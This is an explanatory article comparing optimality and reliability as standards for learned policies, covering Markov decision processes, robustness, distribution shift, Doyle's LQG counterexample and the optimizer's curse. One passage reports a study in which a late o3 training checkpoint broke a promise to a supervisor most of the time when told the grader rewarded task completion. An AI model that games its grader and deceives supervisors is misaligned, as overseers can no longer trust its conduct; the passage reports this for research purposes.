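# Optimality versus reliability as the standard for learned policies

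## What do optimal, reliable, robust and trustworthy mean for a learned policy?

A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A thermostat's policy is simple enough for an engineer to write out by hand. A learned policy, usually a neural network, is fitted to data or experience by a training procedure. It may control a legged robot, a car or a software agent that edits files on someone's behalf. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains policies by trial and reward, has mostly judged them by how much reward they collect on average, and its ideal is the optimal policy, the one that collects the most. Engineers who put controllers into aircraft and chemical plants have mostly started by asking whether the system stays stable and safe when the world differs from the design. The same policy often does well by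 both standards. When it doesn't, somebody has to choose between them, and that choice is hard to discuss without clear definitions of the terms.

### The return and the optimal policy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (everything about the world that matters for what happens next), a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that the policy collects at each step. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle those probabilities, so earlier history adds nothing. One run produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

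$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 35% as much as an immediate reward of the same size.

The value of a state is the return that a policy can expect from there on. Since that return is this step's reward plus the discounted return from wherever the policy lands, the best achievable value $V^\star$ obeys a recursive equation. It is the Bellman optimality equation, and the method built on it, dynamic programming, is the common root of reinforcement learning and optimal control, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a tutorial by researchers from both fields:

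$$V^\star(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\star(s') \Big]$$

The best value of a state is what the best action earns now, plus the discounted best value of the states it leads to. A policy that picks a best action in every state is optimal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, recall the standard result that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it never randomises. One way to find such a policy is to compute the value of each state under some starting policy, switch each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeat until nothing changes.

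The optimal policy can change with the transition probabilities, the reward or the information available to the policy. Suppose a machine can run slowly, earning a reward of 1 per step, or fast, earning 2 per step with a 10% chance each step of a breakdown that ends the run. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, always running slowly is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and always running fast is worth $2/(1-0.9\times0.9)$, about 10.5, so the optimal policy runs fast. If the true chance of a breakdown is 12%, running fast is worth only 9.6 and the optimal policy runs slowly. It also runs slowly if the chance stays at 10% but the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for each breakdown. If wear causes the breakdowns and a sensor measures it, a policy that uses the sensor might run fast on new parts and slowly on old ones, and do better than always running at either speed.

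"Optimal" always means optimal for a given model of the world, a given reward and a given class of policies. For a neural network, that class is the set of functions the network can represent. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that a reward of the usual kind can capture a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms: the four behind expected utility theory and one about time. One of the axioms rules out some risk-sensitive preferences, such as accepting a lower average reward in exchange for certainty. A preference for reliability can be one of these, and then no choice of reward values will express it exactly.

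### What "target" can mean

People use "target" to mean what training maximises, what the trained policy does, or the standard by which they judge the policy. Arguments about optimality go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

A policy optimised for a reward need not be optimal for it. Training is meant to maximise expected return under the training conditions, but trying to maximise a quantity does not guarantee reaching the maximum, a point Abel and colleagues quote from the field's main textbook. Vernade and colleagues write that the popular algorithms for neural networks rest largely on heuristics, follow biased gradients, and can diverge or settle on a suboptimal solution.

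The reward also doesn't determine what the policy will do outside training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through the level. During training, the two behaviors had the same result. Alex Turner made the general point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes the resulting policy value reward for its own sake.

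Whether a given policy tracks reward is then an empirical question, and Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure it. They fine-tuned copies of one model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards. In each set of documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, one without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. So the late checkpoint mostly did what the documents claimed the grader rewarded, even though they also claimed that its developers wanted the opposite.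 The effect was much weaker at an earlier checkpoint, where the figures were 40% and 24%. The study covered intermediate checkpoints and a handful of tasks, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in released models.

### Reliability, robustness, graceful degradation, trustworthiness

Reliability is how consistently a policy performs acceptably over repeated use under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US government framework now under revision, takes a similar definition from an international standard: an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. Someone has to state the requirement and the conditions first, so reliability is as relative as optimality. A policy can have a high average return without being reliable. One that earns 20 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the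 tenth has a higher average (18) than one that earns 12 every time, but if anything under 10 counts as failure, only the second is reliable.

Robustness is how well performance holds up across a stated range of changes or errors. A warehouse robot that completes a thousand runs on dry concrete but falls over on a wet floor is reliable under its stated conditions but not robust to a change of surface. A robot that drops three boxes in ten on every kind of floor is robust to that change but unreliable. NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, so increasing one may reduce the other.

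A policy degrades gracefully if its performance falls in proportion to the change in conditions, with no sudden collapse. A drone that holds its course perfectly in winds up to 10 metres per second but crashes at 11 is robust over the range up to 10, but it does not degrade gracefully. If another drone drifts a little more with each extra metre per second of wind, it degrades gracefully, even though it fails a requirement of perfect tracking at 10.

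*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the similar phrase "graceful failure" for something else: a policy's learned decision about when to pursue the task and when to fall back on a safe alternative, such as giving no answer. A policy with a good fallback can still lose performance abruptly when it switches to that fallback. The paper's experiments also showed that simply optimising expected reward can be a brittle way to learn when to switch.

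A policy is trustworthy when it gives people good evidence for relying on it, including evidence of when it will fail. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where verifiability includes demonstration by objective evidence. If a driving policy goes ten years without an accident but nobody can inspect its tests or say where it stops working, people who rely on it are relying on luck. A delivery robot that works only in daylight is far less robust, but it gives people much better grounds for trust if its test results are published and it dependably signals that it is about to stop at dusk. In NIST's scheme, validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness and form its base. The other characteristics include safety, security, accountability and privacy.

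The literature does not always distinguish these terms. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" as a broad term that includes robustness. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, they divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness, predictability (whether the system can detect when it is likely to fail) and safety, which they define narrowly as a limit on how severe failures get. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

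Rabanser and colleagues make two points that hold under either usage. First, average success doesn't show how failures are distributed. An agent that always fails on the same tasks may have the same score as one that fails at random, but a user can work around only the first agent's failures. Second, these properties are independent of raw capability, so a weaker system can be highly reliable within the limits it was built for.

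### What can shift

Every one of these definitions leans on the phrase "stated conditions". A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by which part of the interaction has changed:

- **Starting state.** Runs begin somewhere new, as when a robot starts from a different position or in a rearranged room.
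- **Dynamics.** The same action in the same state has different consequences. A worn joint would do it, or a wet floor.
- **Observation.** The same state looks different to the policy, because of a noisy sensor or a camera with lower resolution.
- **Reward.** The same events earn different rewards, for instance after an operator begins to charge for energy.
- **Implementation.** The hardware executes the policy differently, say after engineers reduce its numerical precision to fit a smaller chip.

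Each kind of shift may occur between training and use, during use, or both. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule give the policy a new scene at every step, but this change is not a shift because the rule that generates the scenes stays the same. If the obstacles begin to move two cells per step, the dynamics have shifted.

Some shifts are hard to detect from an agent's observations. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored, so it still sees "left" in 70% of starts. Both the starting states and how the camera shows them have shifted, but a monitor that only counted what the camera showed would not detect this until the agent moved.

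A claim that a policy is robust therefore needs to specify the kind of shift it is robust to. In the benchmarks and experiments that Wibowo and colleagues reviewed or ran, no method did best under every kind of shift, and the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed. None of the robustness studies they mapped had tested an observation or implementation shift.

### Two policies compared

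Suppose policy A earns a return of 10 in normal conditions and −50 after a shift, while policy B earns 9 and 8. Let $p$ be the probability that a run has shifted conditions. A's expected return is $10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p$, and B's is $9(1-p) + 8p = 9 - p$. A has the higher expected return only if $p$ is below 1/59, about 1.7%.

| | Normal | After the shift | Mean at $p$ = 1% | Mean at $p$ = 5% |
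|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | −50 | 9.40 | 7.00 |
| Policy B | 9 | 8 | 8.99 | 8.95 |

Training that covers only normal conditions in effect sets $p$ to zero. The nominal model is the model for which a policy is designed or trained, and which its designers treat as exact. A is the better policy on that model, and its training score does not reflect its return of −50 after the shift. B returns 1 less than A in normal conditions. This shortfall is B's conservatism, the return it gives up for protection against the shift. Regret is the return lost relative to the best policy for the conditions that actually held. If A and B are the only candidates, B's regret is 1 in normal conditions and A's is 58 after the shift.

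An operator who knows that $p$ is 1%, makes thousands of runs and can absorb the losses will do better with A. But a hundred independent runs at $p$ = 1% carry a 63% chance of at least one −50, and an operator whom one such loss would ruin has good reason to choose B. The −50 is also only somebody's estimate of the harm a failure does, and it may be wrong. And $p$ is hard to know. To rule out a value of 1/59 or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 176 independent runs without a shift, all drawn from the conditions of actual use. Shifts that nobody foresaw are unlikely to turn up in such a sample.

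Changing the objective still leaves someone to decide what return is good enough. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) defines a reliable policy as one that maximises the probability that the return exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, B always exceeds it and A exceeds it with probability $1-p$, so B is more reliable for every $p$ above zero. With a threshold of 9.5, B never exceeds it, so A is more reliable.

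### Two research cultures

Which of the two policies seems the natural choice depends a good deal on a person's training. Vernade and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "almost synonymous with seeking optimality", whereas control engineers have historically ranked optimality below stability. A system is stable if it stays near a target state whenever it starts near it, and in the stronger version it also converges to that state. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the policy runs. It is roughly like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl.

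An optimal policy can also be stable. In the linear-quadratic problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. Under the optimal policy, the remaining cost falls at each step by exactly the cost incurred in that step. Because it never rises, the remaining cost serves as a Lyapunov function, which shows that the controller is stable. This proof assumes that the linear model is correct. Control theory has many designs that are optimal for their model but fragile in practice, and John Doyle's 1978 counterexample is the famous one. Vernade and colleagues report that a trained policy's performance in a simulated running robot dropped sharply after joint friction changed.

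They trace the divergence between the fields to where each did its work. Reinforcement learning grew up in computer science, on simulators. A simulated robot can fall a million times and use up only computing time, so researchers competed on how fast their algorithms learned and how high they finally scored. Control grew out of engineering, where a physical system must first stay within its limits under disturbances that nobody modelled, and optimality is "often a luxury".

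Control and reinforcement learning came to expect different kinds of evidence. A control paper usually has to supply a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the running system is stable or safe. A reinforcement learning paper succeeds through benchmark results, and the field has embraced what Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general methods with a lot of computation eventually beat human-engineered ones. A certificate, however, is valid only when its assumptions hold, and constructing a Lyapunov function for a complicated system is difficult and takes skill. A benchmark score shows how a policy performs only under the conditions tested.

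Vernade and colleagues agree with the engineers on one technical point: the standard objective of reinforcement learning does not encode stability or constraints. A designer who wants them must write them into the costs, and even then the policy may violate them while it learns. They add that pursuing the optimum does not strictly conflict with behaving well while learning, and that a growing literature on safe reinforcement learning offers guarantees during learning too. Abel and colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind, dissent from within reinforcement learning. They want the field to stop treating learning as the search for a final solution and to study agents that keep adapting, which would move attention away from optimality altogether. They leave open how to evaluate such agents.

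Vernade and colleagues conclude that the two fields differ more in their assumptions and priorities than in the problem they are solving, and that their methods are now converging. That seems right for the mathematics, and the case of A and B fits it, since both camps would accept the 1/59. They would disagree about whether anyone can justifiably say that $p$ is below it. A simulator's author sets $p$, while a plant's operator has to estimate it, often from very little data, and bears the consequences if the estimate is wrong.

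## Why can an optimal controller fail after a small modelling error?

Until the mid-1970s, many control theorists hoped that an optimal controller would survive modelling errors too small to notice. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, their introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, recall two design studies that weakened that hope. In one, which was classified, an optimal controller for a Trident submarine made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. The other, on the F-8C Crusader aircraft, ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" for modifying designs that came from pure theory. Safonov and Fan attribute both disappointments to the theory of the day, which assumed an accurate model and had no measure of how wrong the model could be before the system became unstable.

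### What LQR guarantees

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal policy for the linear-quadratic problem of the previous section. In continuous time the state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, where $u$ is the action, and the designer picks weights $Q$ and $R$ for the cost

$$J = \int \big( x^\top Q x + u^\top R u \big)\, dt$$

The first term penalizes distance from the target and the second penalizes effort. The optimal policy is simply $u = -Kx$, where $x$ is the state and $K$ is a fixed matrix of gains.

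A one-variable example shows how much error such a policy can tolerate. The state of the system $\dot x = x + u$ grows exponentially without control. With cost $qx^2 + u^2$, the optimal gain is $k = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, which exceeds 2 for every positive $q$. If the actuator delivers $m$ times the commanded action, the state follows $\dot x = (1 - mk)x$ and decays to zero whenever $mk > 1$. Because $k > 2$, the system stays stable as long as the actuator delivers at least half the commanded action.

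A system's gain margin is the range of $m$ over which it stays stable. Its phase margin is the extra phase shift it can take before going unstable. A delay causes such a shift by moving an oscillating correction later in its cycle. A shift of half a cycle, or 180 degrees, makes the correction push in the wrong direction.

LQR guarantees phase and gain margins for any number of state variables. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) give these as better than 60 degrees of phase and better than a factor of 2 in gain in either direction. The upward gain margin is in fact unlimited. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, trace these figures to an inequality that Rudolf Kalman proved.

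For a single actuator the argument is short. Imagine sending a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ into the actuator and following it once around the loop, through the machine and back through the controller. It returns multiplied by $-L(\omega)$, a complex number whose size gives the change in amplitude and whose angle gives the change in timing. If $L = -1$ at some frequency, the wave returns exactly as it left and the oscillation sustains itself, which is the border of instability. Kalman's inequality keeps the optimal loop away from that border:

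$$|1 + L(\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency}$$

Suppose a modelling error multiplies the loop by $\mu$. The border of stability is then at $\mu L = -1$, or $L = -1/\mu$. Substituting this into the inequality gives $|\mu - 1| \ge |\mu|$, which can hold only if the real part of $\mu$ is at most 1/2. The system therefore stays stable whenever the real part is larger. If the error only changes the gain by a factor $m$, any $m$ above 1/2 is safe. If it only shifts the phase by an angle $\varphi$, the condition is $\cos\varphi > 1/2$, so any shift under 60 degrees is safe.

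MIT's version of the guarantee requires weights with positive eigenvalues, a cost without cross-terms between state and action, and a controller that measures every component of the state. It also applies to continuous-time systems. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time system on which LQR's tolerance for extra gain shrinks to zero as the weight on control effort approaches zero, even with the full state measured. Since digital controllers act in discrete steps, a designer who puts very little weight on effort can't assume the textbook margins hold.

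### Doyle's counterexample

Most machines don't measure their full state. In MIT's own teaching laboratory, the magnetic levitation rig measures two of its three state variables and the propeller arm only one. The usual way to fill the gap is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the machine and corrects it with each measurement:

$$\dot{\hat x} = A\hat x + Bu + H(y - C\hat x)$$

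Here $\hat x$ is the estimated state, $y$ the measurement, $C\hat x$ the model's predicted measurement, and $H$ a matrix of filter gains that weighs the disturbances in the model against sensor noise. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller applies the LQR gains to this estimate, $u = -K\hat x$. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no policy has a lower average cost. A designer can compute $K$ and $H$ separately, and the combination is still optimal.

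It would be natural to expect LQR's margins to survive in some weaker form. In 1978 John Doyle showed with an example of two state variables that LQG has no guaranteed margins at all:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

The disturbance $w$, with intensity $\sigma$, hits both variables equally. The sensor reads only $x_1$, with noise $v$ of intensity 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. Solving the two design problems gives equal gains on both variables, $K = f\,(1 \;\; 1)$ for the policy and $H = d\,(1 \;\; 1)^\top$ for the filter, where

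$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

Now let the real actuator deliver $m$ times the command, while the filter's model still has $m = 1$. The machine and the filter together form a system with four variables. Its stability depends on a polynomial of degree four, whose coefficients must all be positive. Only the last two coefficients contain $m$, and they give two necessary conditions:

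$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0, \qquad 1 + (1-m)\,df > 0$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ equal 10. The first condition becomes $16 + 200(m-1) > 0$, which fails once the gain has fallen by 8%. The second becomes $1 + 100(1-m) > 0$, which fails once the gain has risen by 1%. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the system can become unstable sooner. Under the complete test, the lower limit is a fall of about 7%. If the controller could measure both variables, the same LQR gains would keep the system stable for every $m$ above 0.2.

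More extreme weights make the design more fragile. At $f = d = 10{,}000$, a rise of one part in a hundred million destabilises it. Both $f$ and $d$ exceed 4 whatever weights the designer chooses, so a rise of 6.25% always destabilises the design. Doyle noted that engineers of the time often lowered the penalty on control effort or assumed larger disturbances to make a design less sensitive, but in this example both changes shrink the margins.

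### Why the optimum is so sensitive

Part of the reason is that the cost function penalizes the sum $x_1 + x_2$, so a state with $x_2 = -x_1$ adds nothing to the cost beyond the control effort of staying there. $x_1$ doesn't move there either. The optimal policy therefore brings the state back along that line only slowly. At $f = 10$, one component of the motion dies out at a rate of 7.9 per unit of time and the other at 0.13. The filter's errors have the same fast and slow components. Lee and colleagues find the same pattern in a related discrete-time example, where the policy and the filter each leave one mode near the edge of stability and the two together are far more sensitive than either alone.

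The margin is wide when both variables are measured, so a slow mode is harmless by itself. The failure comes from how the filter responds to unexpected readings. In its model, disturbances affect both variables equally, so the filter corrects both estimates equally. When the actuator is stronger than modelled, the surplus $(m-1)u$ enters through $x_2$ alone, and equal corrections are wrong. The command has a factor $f$ and the correction a factor $d$, so the actuator's error acts on the system multiplied by $df$, the product in both of Doyle's conditions.

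Doyle's controller leaves little room for error in the gain. For a constant signal (frequency zero), the loop is $L = -df/(1+df)$, which is $-100/101$ when $f = d = 10$. The signal therefore comes back with the same sign and 99% of its size. If the gain is 1% higher, the signal returns at full size, and beyond that it grows. Kalman's inequality would have kept the size of $1 + L$ at 1 or more, but here it is 1/101.

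None of this affects the average cost on the nominal model, where $m$ is exactly 1. A designer who compares policies by that cost alone will therefore prefer the optimal policy to any more robust one.

### What a sturdier filter costs

Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for noise that isn't really there. Fictitious noise at the actuator makes the filter attribute part of every surprise to $x_2$, which is where an actuator error really enters. The cost of doing this can be worked out for his example with $q = \sigma = 60$:

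| Intensity of the fictitious noise | Average cost if the model is exact | Actuator gains that keep the system stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 8,000 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| 3 | 8,310 | 0.90 to 1.02 |
| 60 | 11,690 | 0.77 to 1.07 |

The second design has about 4% higher cost than the first but tolerates twice as much extra gain. If the actuator is 1.5% too strong, the second design still works, while the first is unstable and its average cost is infinite. Raising the tolerance to 7% increases the cost by 46%. These extra costs are the conservatism of the more tolerant designs.

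### Reinforcement learning finds the same optimum

An algorithm that learns from reward without being given a model can still learn a controller that fails after a small change in the system, as Venkataraman and Seiler showed in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They converted Doyle's example to discrete time, with heavier weights, and made the reward the negative of the LQG cost. The optimal controller for this version goes unstable if the gain rises by 0.07% or falls by 2%.

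The researchers then searched for a policy by gradient ascent on the reward, from 30,000 random starting points. The policy had four adjustable numbers and no built-in knowledge of the system. The best one had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and became unstable if the gain rose by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%. To save computing time, the researchers calculated each policy's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so the fragility did not come from too little data. The search came close to the optimum, and policies close to this optimum are fragile.

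A policy with small stability margins may work in a simulator but fail on the physical machine, or work on the robot it was trained on but fail on another of the same model.

The results are less bleak in the second example, a simplified flexible aircraft. The search covered only policies too simple to include the optimal controller, and the policies found in 25 trials scored between about 4% and 18% worse than the optimum. Some of them tolerated a change in gain of only 1.3%, while the most robust tolerated 31%. So policies with similar scores can differ greatly in robustness, and a designer can't tell from the score which ones are robust.

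Adding more random disturbance during training made the margins smaller on Doyle's example. Such disturbances enter the loop from outside and don't reproduce a modelling error, which changes the loop itself. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the policy's actions during training by a random factor that differed from 1 by up to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. In both examples, larger perturbations traded performance on the control objective for wider margins.

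Training across randomly varied models, or domain randomisation, has since become a dominant method for moving robot policies from simulation to hardware, according to *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies the method for LQR, where it works largely because an unstable system has infinite long-run cost. If a policy fails to stabilise even a small share of the models in the training distribution, its average cost is also infinite, so minimising the average enforces stability across the distribution. Minimising the average over short training runs does not enforce stability in this way, because a slow instability may add little cost before the run ends.

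*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) points out that training a controller on randomly sampled models doesn't guarantee stability. The paper gives an algorithm for the linear-quadratic case that keeps every sampled model stable at every step of training, but this guarantee doesn't extend to models outside the sample.

Lee and colleagues show that fragile problems also take more data to learn. They prove a lower bound on the extra cost of any linear controller that an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, once the dataset is large enough. The bound multiplies how sensitive the optimal design is to each unknown parameter by how hard the data make it to estimate that parameter. In their relative of Doyle's example, a single number $\sigma$ sets both the sensor noise and the charge for effort. With $N$ experiments, the bound grows in proportion to

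$$\frac{1}{N \sigma^{3/2}}$$

A better sensor makes this problem harder to learn because the optimal policy relies on it more heavily. If the sensor noise $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 100, a learner needs about 1,000 times as many experiments to come equally close to the optimum. The optimal cost approaches a constant as $\sigma$ falls, so it doesn't reveal the added difficulty.

### Is optimality to blame?

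Lee and colleagues call their version of the example contrived, and Doyle's is unusual in that the disturbance affects both variables equally. If the real disturbance enters only at the actuator, and the machine, the cost function and the intensity of 60 stay the same, the LQG controller is just as optimal but tolerates actuator gains from 0.69 to 1.13. At an intensity of one million, the range widens to between 0.27 and 3.1, and as the intensity grows further, the margins approach LQR's. Whether the optimal controller is fragile therefore depends heavily on the disturbance model, which many designers would specify without much thought.

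A PID controller, a much older kind, stabilises Doyle's machine without any cost function. It adds three terms, proportional to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. With a standard tuning rule, it keeps the machine stable at any gain above a third of the nominal value. However, it reacts so fast that an extra delay of 0.08 time units destabilises it, whereas Doyle's LQG design with $q = \sigma = 1$ tolerates 0.13.

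Controllers designed for robustness can still be fragile. In 1997 Keel and Bhattacharyya perturbed the coefficients of published controllers, several of them designed with the robust control methods that came after Doyle's example. They concluded that a tiny change could destabilise the system. For a magnetic suspension controller, the tolerable change was about $10^{-13}$ per cent by their measure.

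*Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio, 2007) found that much of the apparent fragility came from the way it was measured. The measure divides the smallest destabilising change by the overall size of the coefficients. In the suspension controller, the largest coefficient is nearly a billion billion, but the destabilising change was almost entirely an 80% cut to a coefficient of about 1,500. The resulting ratio is tiny and a poor guide to fragility. Moreira and Basilio instead calculated the percentage by which all the coefficients could vary at once, which was 6.58%.

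One of the examples stayed fragile after this correction. Its designers had optimised one measure of robustness, the tolerance for increases in gain. The controller tolerated a rise to about 3.5 times the nominal gain, but a fall of less than 1% destabilised it. Moreira and Basilio explain that raising the upper limit necessarily moved the lower limit towards the nominal gain. When they optimised a measure that covers gain and phase together, the system tolerated gains from 0.75 to 1.50 times nominal, and the controller's coefficients could vary by 14%. So optimising a single measure of robustness can make a controller fragile to changes that the measure leaves out, just as optimising cost can.

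Some fragility comes from the machine itself. Lee and colleagues point to systems that first move the wrong way in response to a command, and cite long-established results that limit how robust any controller for these systems can be. The remedy in such cases is to redesign the hardware, for example by moving a sensor.

### Recht's case against optimal control as a philosophy

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, writes in *Maximum Principles* (2026) that everyone in machine learning classes treats control as a special kind of optimisation problem, in which you write down a model and a goal, then run an algorithm to find the best policy. In his post *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he argues that this approach is a poor foundation for engineering.

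The argument has two independent parts. The first is that exact solutions are out of reach over a long horizon, so practitioners approximate and can never be sure that they are solving the problem they wrote down. When measurements are also uncertain, the problem is at best PSPACE-complete, meaning in practice that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and at worst undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could. The second is that minimising cost alone produces "cheap, fragile garbage". Recht calls LQR's robustness margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because they can vanish once the controller has to estimate the state, so they don't show that optimisation itself brings robustness.

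Recht concedes that optimal control helps structure the design process. An engineer who has to tune several control loops at once would rather adjust the weights $Q$ and $R$ than a few dozen unrelated gains. The weights also help the engineer make sense of the many possible designs near one that already works. Recht therefore sees optimal control as a local tool, and he attributes real robustness to engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

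The concession is better supported than the most sweeping claim, that every optimal control problem of reasonable complexity beyond LQR is both intractable and inherently fragile. LQG is a counterexample to the claim of intractability, since a computer can solve it quickly. The claim of inherent fragility goes further than Doyle's proof, which shows only that LQG does not guarantee any stability margin. For the machine Doyle analyzed, a different noise model gives an optimal controller with wide margins. Doyle concluded only that designers have to test the margins of each design.

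Recht also says that engineers must write everything they care about into the cost function, the constraints or the method of solution. Many defenders of optimisation would agree, and robust methods such as H-infinity control, which optimises against a worst case, do part of this formally. But someone who knows the machine has to decide what to include. In Doyle's example, that would have had to include the possibility of an actuator being 1% stronger than specified on its data sheet.

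## Why does choosing the policy with the best score favour overestimated ones?

In Doyle's example, the designer could calculate exactly how well every policy performed, at least on the nominal model. Teams that train policies usually have to estimate this. They run each candidate a limited number of times, or score it on a model fitted to data, and keep the one with the best score. Every score is partly luck, and the winner has usually had more good luck than the others. Its score therefore tends to be too high, even when the scoring method is unbiased for each candidate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

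### Ten equally good policies

Suppose ten policies all have a true expected return of 100, and a tester scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased (right on average), but the highest of the ten averages 101.54. The highest score's average overestimate is 0.85 with three policies, about 2.5 with a hundred, and about 3.2 with a thousand.

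A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that the effect doesn't depend on the policies being equal or the errors being normal. Let $J_i$ be the true expected return of policy $i$ and $\hat J_i$ its score. Let $w$ be the policy with the highest score and $b$ the one with the highest true return. Then

$$\hat J_w - J_w \;\ge\; \hat J_w - J_b \;\ge\; \hat J_b - J_b$$

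The first step holds because no true return exceeds $J_b$, and the second because no score exceeds $\hat J_w$. The right-hand side is the error in the score of one fixed policy, which is zero on average. So, on average, the winner's score is at least as high as its true return.

The overestimate shrinks as the candidates' true returns get further apart. If the true returns of three policies are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart, a tester picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) and are much larger than the ones first printed. Errors that all the candidates share do less damage. An easy set of test scenarios that raises every score equally doesn't change which policy wins, which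 is a reason to test all the candidates on the same scenarios.

### A wrong estimate or a wrong choice?

If ten policies are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is picked, however wrong the winning score is. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate optimistic but doesn't imply a bad decision. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the choice from the estimate in simulated experiments that compare several treatments. Picking the treatment with the highest average did well on regret, which depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks. No single method was best for estimating how good the winner was, and corrections that reduced the bias could make the estimate noisier.

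The estimate matters when someone bases another decision on it. An operator whose existing controller reliably returns 101 would do worse by replacing it with the winner of the ten, whose score averages 101.54 but whose true return is 100. The same error can affect claims of reliability. If a team tests twenty policies for a hundred runs each, and each has a true failure rate of 1%, about seven will finish without a failure. The team could pick one of those seven and report that it never failed.

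### The controllers that looked best

Computing an optimal controller from an estimated model is also a selection by score. The computation compares every possible setting of the gains, and the estimated model supplies all the scores. Bernat, Chen and colleagues, in *The driver and the engineer* (2020), studied how far this can mislead a designer. Doyle was one of the researchers. Their system has two state variables, both measured, and a single actuator that pushes both equally:

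$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\alpha & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x_t + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} u_t + w_t$$

The random disturbance $w_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.4 in each variable, and the cost is the long-run average of $\|x\|^2 + u^2$. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how hard the system is to control. At $\alpha = 0$ both variables respond identically to the actuator, so no controller can close a gap between them. At large $\alpha$ the first variable grows explosively. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.02$ (nearly uncontrollable), 0.6 (benign) and 8 (highly unstable). The lowest possible cost is about 4 in the benign case and roughly ten times that in the other two.

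Each of the 100 trials per setting fed random inputs to the simulated system, fitted the two matrices to the resulting data by least squares, and computed the controller that would be optimal if the fit were exact. With enough data, the controllers approached the true optimum in all three settings. With little data at $\alpha = 0.02$, many of them destabilised the real system. Most of these unstable controllers had a predicted cost below the true optimum, so ranking by predicted cost would place them above the best possible controller.

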